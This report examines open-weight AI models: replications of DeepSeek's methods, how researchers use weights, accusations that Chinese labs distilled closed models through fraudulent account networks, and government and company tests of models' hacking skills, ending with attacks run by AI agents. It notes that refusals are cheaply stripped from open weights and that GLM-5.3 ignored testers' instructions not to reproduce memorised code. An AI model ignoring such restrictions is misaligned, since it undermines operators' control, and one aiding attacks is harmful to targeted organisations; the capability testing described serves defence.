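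Other teams worked at a larger scale and could compare their results with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had tried its reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, and reported a score of 47 percent on AIME 2024, the mathematics contest. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to the same model and reached only 30 percent. They suggested in *DAPO* (2025) that the R1 paper may have left out critical details. They then raised the score to 50 percent in five steps:

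1. Their software had penalised every answer that ran past the length limit, even when the reasoning was sound. Ignoring those answers raised the score to 36.
2. GRPO limits how much more likely one update can make a token. A token with a 1 percent chance could rise only to 1.2 percent, so the model rarely explored unusual steps. A looser upper limit raised the score to 38.
3. A penalty that grew gradually as an answer became too long raised it to 41.
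4. GRPO gives every answer equal weight, whatever its length. Giving every token equal weight raised the score to 42.
5. Replacing problems on which all 16 attempts succeeded or all failed, which teach the model nothing, raised the score to 50.

The team published its code and its 17,000 training problems, so others did not have to repeat the search.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the older PPO method in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and beat DeepSeek's Qwen result on AIME and two other tests. They reported needing a tenth as many training steps, but each step used 8,192 attempts, compared with 512 when DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. If DeepSeek also used 512 for the Qwen model, Hu and colleagues needed about 60 percent more attempts in total. Another group reported in *SRPO* (2025) a score of 50.0 on AIME, and 41.6 on a programming test where DeepSeek's Qwen model scored 40.2.

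AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 47 and 50 percent is one problem. These teams matched DeepSeek's result for a mid-sized model, but the margins are too small to show that they improved on it. They also did not rebuild R1, which scored 79.8 percent on the same contest and started from a model about 20 times larger.

The ByteDance and Tsinghua team's speed is still some evidence that publishing methods helps. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months after o1 appeared. After DeepSeek published its method, the ByteDance and Tsinghua team needed eight weeks to match it on a mid-sized model and publish the details DeepSeek had left out. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek had a much bigger job and may have started before o1 appeared.

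Zhang and colleagues list 15 reinforcement learning projects outside DeepSeek, all of which used DeepSeek's basic approach of rewarding answers that a program can check. GRPO itself was not essential. Only five projects, among them Xiaomi's MiMo, used it as published, while the others used PPO, variants of the two methods or other algorithms. At least 13 of the 15 also started from a Qwen model, in some cases one that DeepSeek had fine-tuned. DeepSeek's methods were therefore useful to small teams largely because Alibaba had published weights to try them on.

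V3's architecture also spread through reuse of its weights. In November 2025 the American company Deep Cogito released Cogito v2.1, a fine-tuned version of V3. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) describes Cogito v2.1 as the leading American open-weight model of the time. Deep Cogito avoided the cost of training a base model, but it did not develop V3's architecture further.

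### What researchers do with weights

In the first half of 2026, 44.0 percent of research papers that used a single family of language models used an open-weight one, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026). A model family is a line of related models, such as GPT or Qwen. Dunivin, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model as a research tool or studied one. Of the papers from the first half of 2026, 35.7 percent used only one family.

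The other papers used several model families, and 87.2 percent of these papers included at least one with open weights. Across both groups, about 72 percent of papers used an open-weight family.

Open-weight use has grown quickly, but Dunivin concludes that this is "not a general turn toward open science". Among papers that used a single model family, Qwen accounted for half of the open-weight choices. Llama's share of those papers fell from 12.0 percent in 2025 to 8.6 percent in 2026, the year Meta released its new flagship with closed weights. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 percent of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 percent of papers with no visible link to China. Papers from Chinese institutions were slightly less likely than the others to use non-Chinese open-weight models.

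Many researchers may therefore choose Qwen because it is good, cheap or familiar, whether or not they care about openness. Dunivin also classifies papers by model family, so a paper counts toward Qwen even if its authors only sent prompts to the model through an API.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed access to weights, and 137 that used closed models. It found eight kinds of use. Five were impossible without weights, including compressing a model, combining it with another and continuing its original training on new text. Fine-tuning a model and examining its internal workings usually needed weights, because closed companies' APIs allow only limited versions of both. Only prompting, which means sending inputs and studying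 the outputs, did not need weights, and researchers with closed models did almost nothing else.

This is good evidence that weights allow more kinds of research. It does not show how much research would disappear without them, because the team chose the 258 papers for needing weights.

Some research on how models reason and how to make them safe has relied on open weights. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, TikTok and a Beijing university, examined whether R1-style training teaches a model to check its work. It found that Qwen2.5 models already did so before any reinforcement learning, so the many replications that used Qwen were a poor test. The researchers repeated the training on 10 starting models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and also saw the behaviour emerge in small models from outside the Qwen family. They needed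 the weights of models that had not yet been fine-tuned, and companies rarely offer such models through an API.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, credit R1's release with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier, including work by Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. They also describe experiments where leaving dangerous biology out of the training text greatly reduced what a model knew about it. To test whether an attacker could put that knowledge back, researchers have to fine-tune the model as an attacker would. They don't always need the weights for such work, though, since several studies the paper cites on undoing safety training used closed companies' fine-tuning APIs.

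### Whether the best models benefit

All this research could widen the use of AI without making the most capable models any better. One obstacle is that most open-weight developers don't release what others would need to reproduce their models. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) set out to rebuild R1 completely in three steps, and its page lists only one as finished. For that step, the team used R1 to write 350,000 worked solutions and trained a model with 7 billion weights on them. The model scored 52.7 on AIME 2024, against 51.3 for DeepSeek's own model of that size, but 89.0 on an easier mathematics test, against 93.5 for DeepSeek's. The two unfinished steps are harder. One is to repeat R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and the other is to take a base model through the whole process to produce a reasoning model.

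A company that fine-tunes V3 therefore inherits choices it cannot inspect or redo. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that when developers share neither data nor code, their early decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

Companies with closed models still build the most capable ones, and they explain little about how. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 is a clear example, but it is hard to establish that companies in general publish less. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It analysed 104,226 papers that cite foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks. In computer science, the share with at least one author from industry fell from 19.2 percent in 2018–2022 to 9.1 percent in 2023–2025. But the number of papers per year in the whole collection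 nearly tripled, so companies may have written as many papers as before, or more, while universities wrote far more.

In the same study, the share of papers that fine-tuned or built on a model fell from 17.0 to 14.9 percent between the two periods, while the share that used one unchanged rose from 17.8 to 21.4 percent. Trišović and Sivaloganathan call this a boom in using models rather than building them. But the total number of papers grew from 8,027 to 23,494 a year, so the number that fine-tuned or built on a model rose from about 1,400 to about 3,500 a year. Most of the scientists doing this were adapting models to their own subjects, not trying to advance the frontier.

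R1 encouraged other companies to publish. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent increased theirs eight- or ninefold. These figures come from Hugging Face, which hosts the models and benefits from the trend. The number of releases also does not show whether any of them contained a new idea.

However, closed companies may have adopted DeepSeek's improvements without saying so. If they did, openness has already advanced the best models in a way outsiders cannot measure.

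### Who pays for training

Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues that openness can speed research only if someone keeps paying for the models. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026), published on 28 July 2026, four days after the industry letter on open weights, compares open models with open-source software, which depends on programmers donating their time. A training run also needs expensive chips and electricity, so volunteers cannot sustain it in the same way.

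Publishing results makes experiments harder to fund. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and its result would be worth $4 million to each of five companies. The experiment is worth doing, since the companies would gain $20 million in total, but none would pay for it alone if it had to share the result. Secrecy gives a company a reason to pay, but its competitors may then spend another $10 million each to learn the same thing. Whether secrecy or publishing works better depends on how long a secret lasts. If Liang is right that rivals soon catch up anyway, a company loses little by publishing.

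Some companies, such as Nvidia, Meta and the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, pay for open models because they earn money elsewhere. In March 2026 Nvidia brought together eight laboratories, including Mistral and Perplexity, to build open models near the frontier, according to NDTV. Such funding lasts as long as it suits the company's business.

Artzi thinks China's industrial policy could matter most. Outsiders cannot tell how much Chinese laboratories depend on state subsidies, so Artzi calls the policy only "likely". But Artzi argues that a disciplined and wealthy state could keep open models going where private companies would stop. Artzi also writes that open models are "largely hitchhiking" on closed companies' spending if the claims about distillation are true. That spending would then explain part of the apparent speed of open research. Artzi works for both Google DeepMind and Cornell,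 and describes open models as a lifeline for academic research, including Artzi's own.

Governments could also pay, and the form of support seems to matter. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers with only public funding used open-weight models 5.0 percentage points more often than papers with no known funder. Papers whose authors received cloud credits from companies were 3.8 points less likely to use them, other things being equal. Researchers can run any model on a donated chip or a public supercomputer, but they can spend credits only on one company's platform.

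The finding about credits is fragile, because the estimate shrank to 1.1 points and lost statistical significance among papers with complete data on authors' countries. All these figures concern money for using and adapting models, and training a competitive model from scratch costs far more. The Swiss consortium that trained one on public supercomputers is a rare exception.

### What a fair test would measure

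The time one team takes to use or improve on another's discovery is a more useful measure of whether openness speeds research than a model's popularity. Downloads are easy to count, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) combines Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 with details of each model's training, documentation and access restrictions. But *The ATOM Report* (2026) cautions that small specialised models can dominate such counts "while having minimal impact on technological advancements".

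Researchers could test the value of publishing methods by comparing techniques that companies explained in full with similar ones that they only announced. R1 and o1 are one such pair, but one pair is too few to show a general effect. The sample would also have to include published techniques that nobody adopted, because looking only at famous successes like R1 would exaggerate the effect.

For weights, the best test cases are models that a company first kept closed and later published. Meta released Muse Spark with closed weights in April 2026 and published an open version in October. Researchers could count the papers that fine-tune or examine it before and after the open release, and do the same for a model that stayed closed. They would also have to check whether the total amount of such research had grown, since some scientists would switch to Muse Spark from Qwen or Llama.

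A test of whether openness speeds research should also measure whether companies spend less on research when rivals can copy the results. If they do, faster follow-on work might not make up for the discoveries missed for lack of funding.

The hardest thing to measure is how much open research contributes to the most capable models, because only closed companies know which published techniques they use. They could share this with an independent auditor in confidence, or let their engineers answer an anonymous survey. Without this information, the test would miss the gains that closed companies make from open work, and so understate the value of openness.

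## How much open-weight models owe to distillation

Closed companies may be using open research without saying so, but most of the public argument is about open developers learning from closed models. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of training open-weight models on answers collected from closed ones. If the accusations are true, some of the apparent speed of open research is due to closed companies' spending, as Artzi suspected.

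### How one model learns from another

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. They trained a small model to match the probabilities that a large one gave to every possible answer. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model, because its API does not reveal enough about those probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. What people now call distillation is simpler:

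1. A developer writes many questions or tasks that call for the skill it wants.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers, such as code that fails a test.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token, just as the student earlier learned to predict text from the web.

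A developer still has to train a competent student model first, which takes trillions of tokens of ordinary text. For this reason, Helen Toner said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that nobody can steal a whole model by distillation. Distillation can only help a developer speed up or skip some stages of making its own.

Most of the saving comes from not having to find good solutions by trial and error. R1-Zero learned nothing from a problem if all its attempts failed, but a student with a teacher gets a worked solution. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning brought a 32-billion-weight Alibaba model to 47 percent on AIME 2024, while training the same model on R1's answers instead brought it to 72.6 percent. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) includes the second figure in a comparison of students of different sizes.

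The student also needs little text at this stage. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, whereas V3's main training run used 14.8 trillion, about 3,700 times as many. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives the price of Anthropic's Fable, one of the most expensive models on sale, as $50 per million output tokens. Even at that price, 4 billion tokens would cost only $200,000.

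Student models don't match their teacher equally well on every task, though. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student scored within three points of R1 on a mathematics test but more than nine points lower on graduate-level science. A student with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9 percent on AIME.

### Permitted and forbidden teachers

Companies routinely distill their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Companies can also train on the output of other developers' models where the terms allow it. Thinking Machines, an American startup, used Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to write early training data for its Inkling model. The investment firm Sequoia Capital points out in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that Thinking Machines could do this lawfully with a Chinese open model but could not have used GPT or Claude in the same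 way.

OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but a customer who ignores these terms is breaking a contract. Toner adds that a company that recreates a competitor's training data this way might also be acquiring trade secrets improperly. Companies rarely object to academics who distill their models for research.

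The accusations against Chinese developers therefore concern both their purpose, which was to build rival products, and their methods. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory that wants Claude's answers has to get them through resellers or under a false identity.

### The accusations and the evidence for them

The first accusation against DeepSeek came within days of R1's release. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024 and believed they might be linked to DeepSeek. OpenAI said it had found signs of distillation, and David Sacks at the White House said there was "substantial evidence" of it. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative* noted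 that OpenAI had given no proof. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was still distilling its models, using "new, obfuscated methods" to avoid detection, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

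| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, scores for other models' answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and the use of several tools together |

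Claude's hidden reasoning is especially valuable to a rival. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. To reach Claude, the companies used resellers that spread traffic over networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and technical data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its most telling evidence is that nearly half of the traffic in MiniMax's campaign moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. An ordinary customer might also switch quickly, but Anthropic says the timing of the campaign matched MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records,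 and it competes with all three companies it accused. None of them had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about another campaign, by operators it linked to Alibaba. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that they had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, through almost 25,000 accounts. That was more than the other three companies combined. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

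On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that they listed the models each company had used, including 18 American ones for Moonshot AI. They also accused Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

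The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the data it obtained by distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The objection is fair, but the price of the answers would probably add little. The figure also omits the much larger amount that the American companies had spent on building the teacher models.

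The latest accusation came in November 2026, in a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China. Its third finding is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The chairmen's foreword cites federal investigations and lists the September advisory among the committees' sources, so the finding is not fully independent of that advisory. The finding also blames American firms for helping to supply training data to Chinese developers. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* identifies these firms as data-labelling companies. To the extent that Chinese developers bought their data from such firms, they did not need to take it from closed models.

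The evidence that outsiders can check most easily comes from Chinese researchers. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job notices and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and training an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages. These papers show that Chinese developers used the output of American models to train Chinese ones, but not how much the strongest Chinese models gained from it, since the projects were small and mostly aimed at improving small models.

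### What the accused and their defenders reply

In July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice is widespread in both countries, according to a summary by Toner's research centre at Georgetown University. In talks in Chengdu the same month, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but did not promise specific measures. None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the September advisory, though DeepSeek had earlier denied that it built R1 by copying OpenAI's outputs.

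Others defend the technique without denying that Chinese companies use it. The signers of the July 2026 industry letter defended distillation and, according to the website Noqta, asked for targeted legal rules instead of sweeping bans. Nvidia, which led the letter, openly trains on other developers' models, and startups that signed it want cheap training data. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that Western laboratories also distill, since they pay human experts to write out their reasoning and train on that. But those experts agreed to sell their work. American companies can less easily defend their treatment of the writers and artists now suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. That may make the companies' complaints about distillation hypocritical, but it doesn't affect whether the complaints are true.

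The main dispute is over how much distillation contributes. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner, who supports measures against distillation and served on OpenAI's board until 2023, told the Senate that public information did not show how significant distillation was, and that it was unlikely to be the sole or even primary factor.

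### How much of the progress it explains

The size of the campaigns suggests that the benefit varied greatly between companies. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Ai2's Olmo 3, considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude too few to matter much. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on more than five times as many examples. Lambert estimates that Moonshot AI and MiniMax together could have gathered 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. That is enough to improve a model noticeably, since Olmo 3's main fine-tuning set had 20 billion. But Lambert warns that a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse, and that finding out which answers help is a research problem.

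In *How distillation is used today*, written in the summer of 2026, Lambert argues mainly that distillation has become less important. Developers use it mostly to start a model off in a new skill. They then rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, so another model's answers are of little use. Companies now do much more reinforcement learning than they did two years ago. Lambert and Beren both build models with data from other models, so they have an interest in keeping the practice respectable, but they also know from experience how much it helps.

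R1-Zero learned to reason without a teacher model's worked solutions, so a laboratory without a teacher could also develop reasoning, though less efficiently. Beren adds that China has plenty of experts who could write training examples if American models became unavailable, and suspects that Chinese laboratories prefer distillation because it is cheaper and easier. The argument is weaker for newer models, because text from reasoning models is now all over the web and a developer can hardly be sure that its base model has learned nothing from it.

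Nobody seems to have measured how many months distillation takes off open models' lag. The closest estimate is Epoch AI's weak guess that distillation lets a developer reach broad capabilities with several times less computing. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3 outperformed other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation, because Ai2, Olmo 3's developer, used other improvements too. Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so distillation alone could not close the gap.

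The threefold saving in computing is hard to convert into time. If computing needs fall fourfold a year, the rate Patel and colleagues cited, the saving is worth about nine and a half months of ordinary progress (log 3 / log 4 ≈ 0.79 years), which is longer than the whole lag on general indices. But this assumes that a developer without a closed model to learn from would have no substitute. If it could hire experts or learn from another open model, it would lose much less time, perhaps only a month or two.

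A controlled experiment would give a better answer. Ai2, for example, could train the same base model twice, once with data from closed models and once without, then put both through the same reinforcement learning and compare them. Ai2 already publishes its training data, so others could check the result.

### Whether test scores reveal a teacher

Some analysts look for signs of distillation in the models themselves. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* noted that Kimi K3 scored close to American models on general tests but only 32.2 percent on writing software exploits, compared with 76.2 percent for the American models. It says Moonshot AI may have trained K3 mostly on answers from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so those answers would teach coding and general knowledge but little hacking.

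This is possible, but other explanations fit the same scores:

- K3's general scores may flatter it, as public tests tend to do for open-weight models.
- American companies have more computing power for reinforcement learning, which matters most for long, difficult tasks such as writing an exploit. Lambert says they are also far ahead on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, and Anthropic's filters do not target physics.
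- Chinese models already trailed American ones in hacking in early 2025, according to CAISI's figures, more than a year before Anthropic launched Fable with its current filters.
- Moonshot AI may have put less effort into hacking than into the coding skills its customers pay for.

The timing also makes it unlikely that K3 was distilled mainly from Fable. Moonshot AI released K3 only 37 days after Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public. MiniMax's quick change of target shows that a company can start collecting answers from a new model within a day, so Moonshot AI could have used some of Fable's in the last stages of training. It could not have built most of K3 on them, and Lambert thinks they probably had no effect. Moonshot AI would have had more time to use answers from older Claude models.

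GLM-5.3's hacking skills, which Anthropic's researchers likened to those of the restricted Mythos Preview, are harder to explain by distillation. Unless Z.ai had secret access to Mythos, it either developed much of this ability itself or learned it from publicly available models. The agencies accuse Z.ai of using GPT-5.5, though OpenAI limits ordinary users' access to its models' hacking skills.

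Chinese models sometimes say they are Claude, which is better evidence of distillation than a low score. Lambert explains that a model trained on Claude's reasoning learns to repeat phrases common in it, including Claude's name. However, a model could also pick up these phrases from conversations people posted online. A model's claim to be Claude also doesn't show how much any training on Claude's reasoning improved it.

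### What would happen if open models lost their teachers

If open-weight developers depend on closed models, American companies could slow them by cutting off access, as Amodei wants them to do with industrial-scale distillation. The effect would be greatest in new skills, where closed companies are first and no open model can yet serve as a teacher. In older skills, such as mathematics, developers have many teachers to choose from. Lambert has also found that the strongest model is often not the best teacher and that a smaller one can work better.

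Several analysts expect Chinese laboratories to recover. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill?* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most, because large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have valuable data of their own. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs from more advanced companies.

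A cutoff would also slow some of the companies it was meant to protect. American companies that use Kimi as a teacher model, as Thinking Machines did, would have had a weaker teacher if Kimi had improved more slowly. Closed companies can study the methods and weights that open developers publish, so a slower open field would give them fewer ideas to borrow. They would lose much less than the open developers, because they do most of the expensive research themselves.

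Closed companies would suffer more directly, through the effect on their customers. Toner warns that stricter checks would catch legitimate users along with distillers. The September advisory suggests that providers quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why.

Lambert thinks completely blocking distillation is close to impossible while companies sell access through APIs. The surest protection is to keep a model for the company's own products or for vetted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but then the company gives up most of its sales of that model. The House committees recommend a national programme with "lawful access" to American frontier models for training open-weight ones, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Closed companies would need a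 reason to agree, since they would be helping to train free competitors.

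## What attackers and defenders do with open-weight models

Anyone can download open-weight models, including criminals and the people who defend against them. Most of the evidence concerns hacking, because government institutes test models on it and security companies investigate real attacks. There is much less evidence on biology.

### Kimi K3 against the best closed models

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a few days before Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights. Their main test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built to measure how well a model turns a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains how it works:

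1. The model receives a copy of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with a real flaw in it. It also receives the patch that fixes the flaw.
2. It tries to build the most powerful attack it can from that flaw.
3. A program checks 16 markers of progress. The lower ones include crashing the software. The highest is running any code the attacker likes, which amounts to taking control.
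4. The score is the share of markers the model reached across 41 flaws.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32 percent for K3 and 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, which cites the South China Morning Post. The best closed models used an average of 20 of the 41 flaws to run their own code, while K3 used none. K3's true success rate could still be above zero, since a model that succeeds on 7 percent of such tasks would fail on all 41 about one time in twenty (0.93^41 ≈ 0.05). But chance cannot explain a difference as large as 0 against 20.

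The institutes also ran K3 ten times on "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, versus 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone has given it a way in. But the simulated network has no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms.

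The American companies' outer filters were off for these tests because the institutes wanted to measure everything the models could do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The gap between 32 and 76 percent therefore shows how far K3 trails in ability, but a criminal with an ordinary account would get less help from a closed model than the 76 percent figure suggests, because the public versions have the filters on.

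The security company Irregular also found K3 better than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in the same set. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports no verified solutions by K3 on a harder set called FrontierCyber.

### GLM-5.3 and its testers

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back its weights for two weeks of safety testing. The company had kept GLM-5.2's base model and changed only the later training. On the *GLM-5.3* model page, it writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and gives its own scores.

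Three other groups also tested the model. Fasano and colleagues ran Anthropic's tests, and Kumari's (2026) *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* reports many of the detailed results. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* covers the findings of Irregular and CAISI.

| Tester | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
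|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding flaws, 1,507 tasks (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Fable 5: 83.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 83.6% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench score | 54.4% | Fable 5: 78.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 76.5% |
| Z.ai | Attacks built within six hours, 869 tasks (ExploitGym) | 130 | Fable 5: 247; GPT-5.6 Sol: 293 |
| Anthropic | Complete attacks in 410 attempts on ExploitBench | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of a program, 100 tasks | 4 | Mythos Preview: 6 |
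| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |
| CAISI | Overall hacking ability | Best open-weight model so far | About four months ahead |

GLM-5.3 looks almost equal to a restricted American model in Anthropic's results, but well behind in those of its developer, Z.ai. The main reason is that the two companies compared it with different models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April, and Z.ai used newer models. Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so Anthropic's near tie fits CAISI's estimate of a four-month gap quite well.

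Z.ai and Anthropic also scored ExploitBench differently. Z.ai gave credit for partial progress and merged the best results from three rounds, which raises the score, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks. Six more successes in 410 attempts could easily be luck, so Anthropic's test does not show that Mythos Preview was better. Irregular's figures suggest a wider gap, but GPT-6 Astra faced different scenarios.

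A 12 percent success rate is more worrying than it sounds because attackers can try again. If every attempt on a flaw had a 12 percent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 72 percent of the time (1 − 0.88^10 ≈ 0.72). The real figure is probably lower, since successes are likely to cluster on the easier flaws.

Irregular's tests also give a reason to distrust high scores. Help Net Security reports that Irregular's researchers told GLM-5.3 not to write out code memorised from training, but the model repeatedly did so and used that code to reach correct answers. Such scores overstate how well the model would do on unfamiliar software. Ignoring instructions is also more of a problem for defenders than for attackers, because a company that lets a model work on its own network needs it to follow restrictions.

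Anthropic also had people work alongside the model, which is closer to how attackers use it. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another flaw. The model combined them into a working attack in eight hours. According to Kumari, this took 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. People who have not updated their software are most at risk from attacks like this, because both flaws were already known.

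Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply, so an attacker can use all the ability these tests measured. Running the full-size model is harder because a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out.

### What the tests found on biology

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer could get a high grade.

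The result shows that GLM-5.2 refuses less, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The American models had their filters on, so the test compared the products people can use rather than the models' underlying knowledge. To measure marginal risk, testers would have to give people real laboratory tasks and compare those who have the model with those who have only textbooks and the web.

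### Attacks that used open-weight models

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had succeeded with an open-weight model. By October 2026, security companies had described several attackers who used such models.

The largest case is a campaign by Vapor Panda, a hacking group that the American security company CrowdStrike links to China. In the 11 days from 17 October, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). Its targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. The group used ARTEX, an open-source program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides the work between several AI agents. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek's model, and partly on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike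 could not identify. A person chose the targets and stepped in with instructions in Chinese.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers went on to install malware or explore the network at nine organisations. It told CyberScoop that they had broken into about 140, but The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains that this count includes cases in which the company had only moderate confidence.

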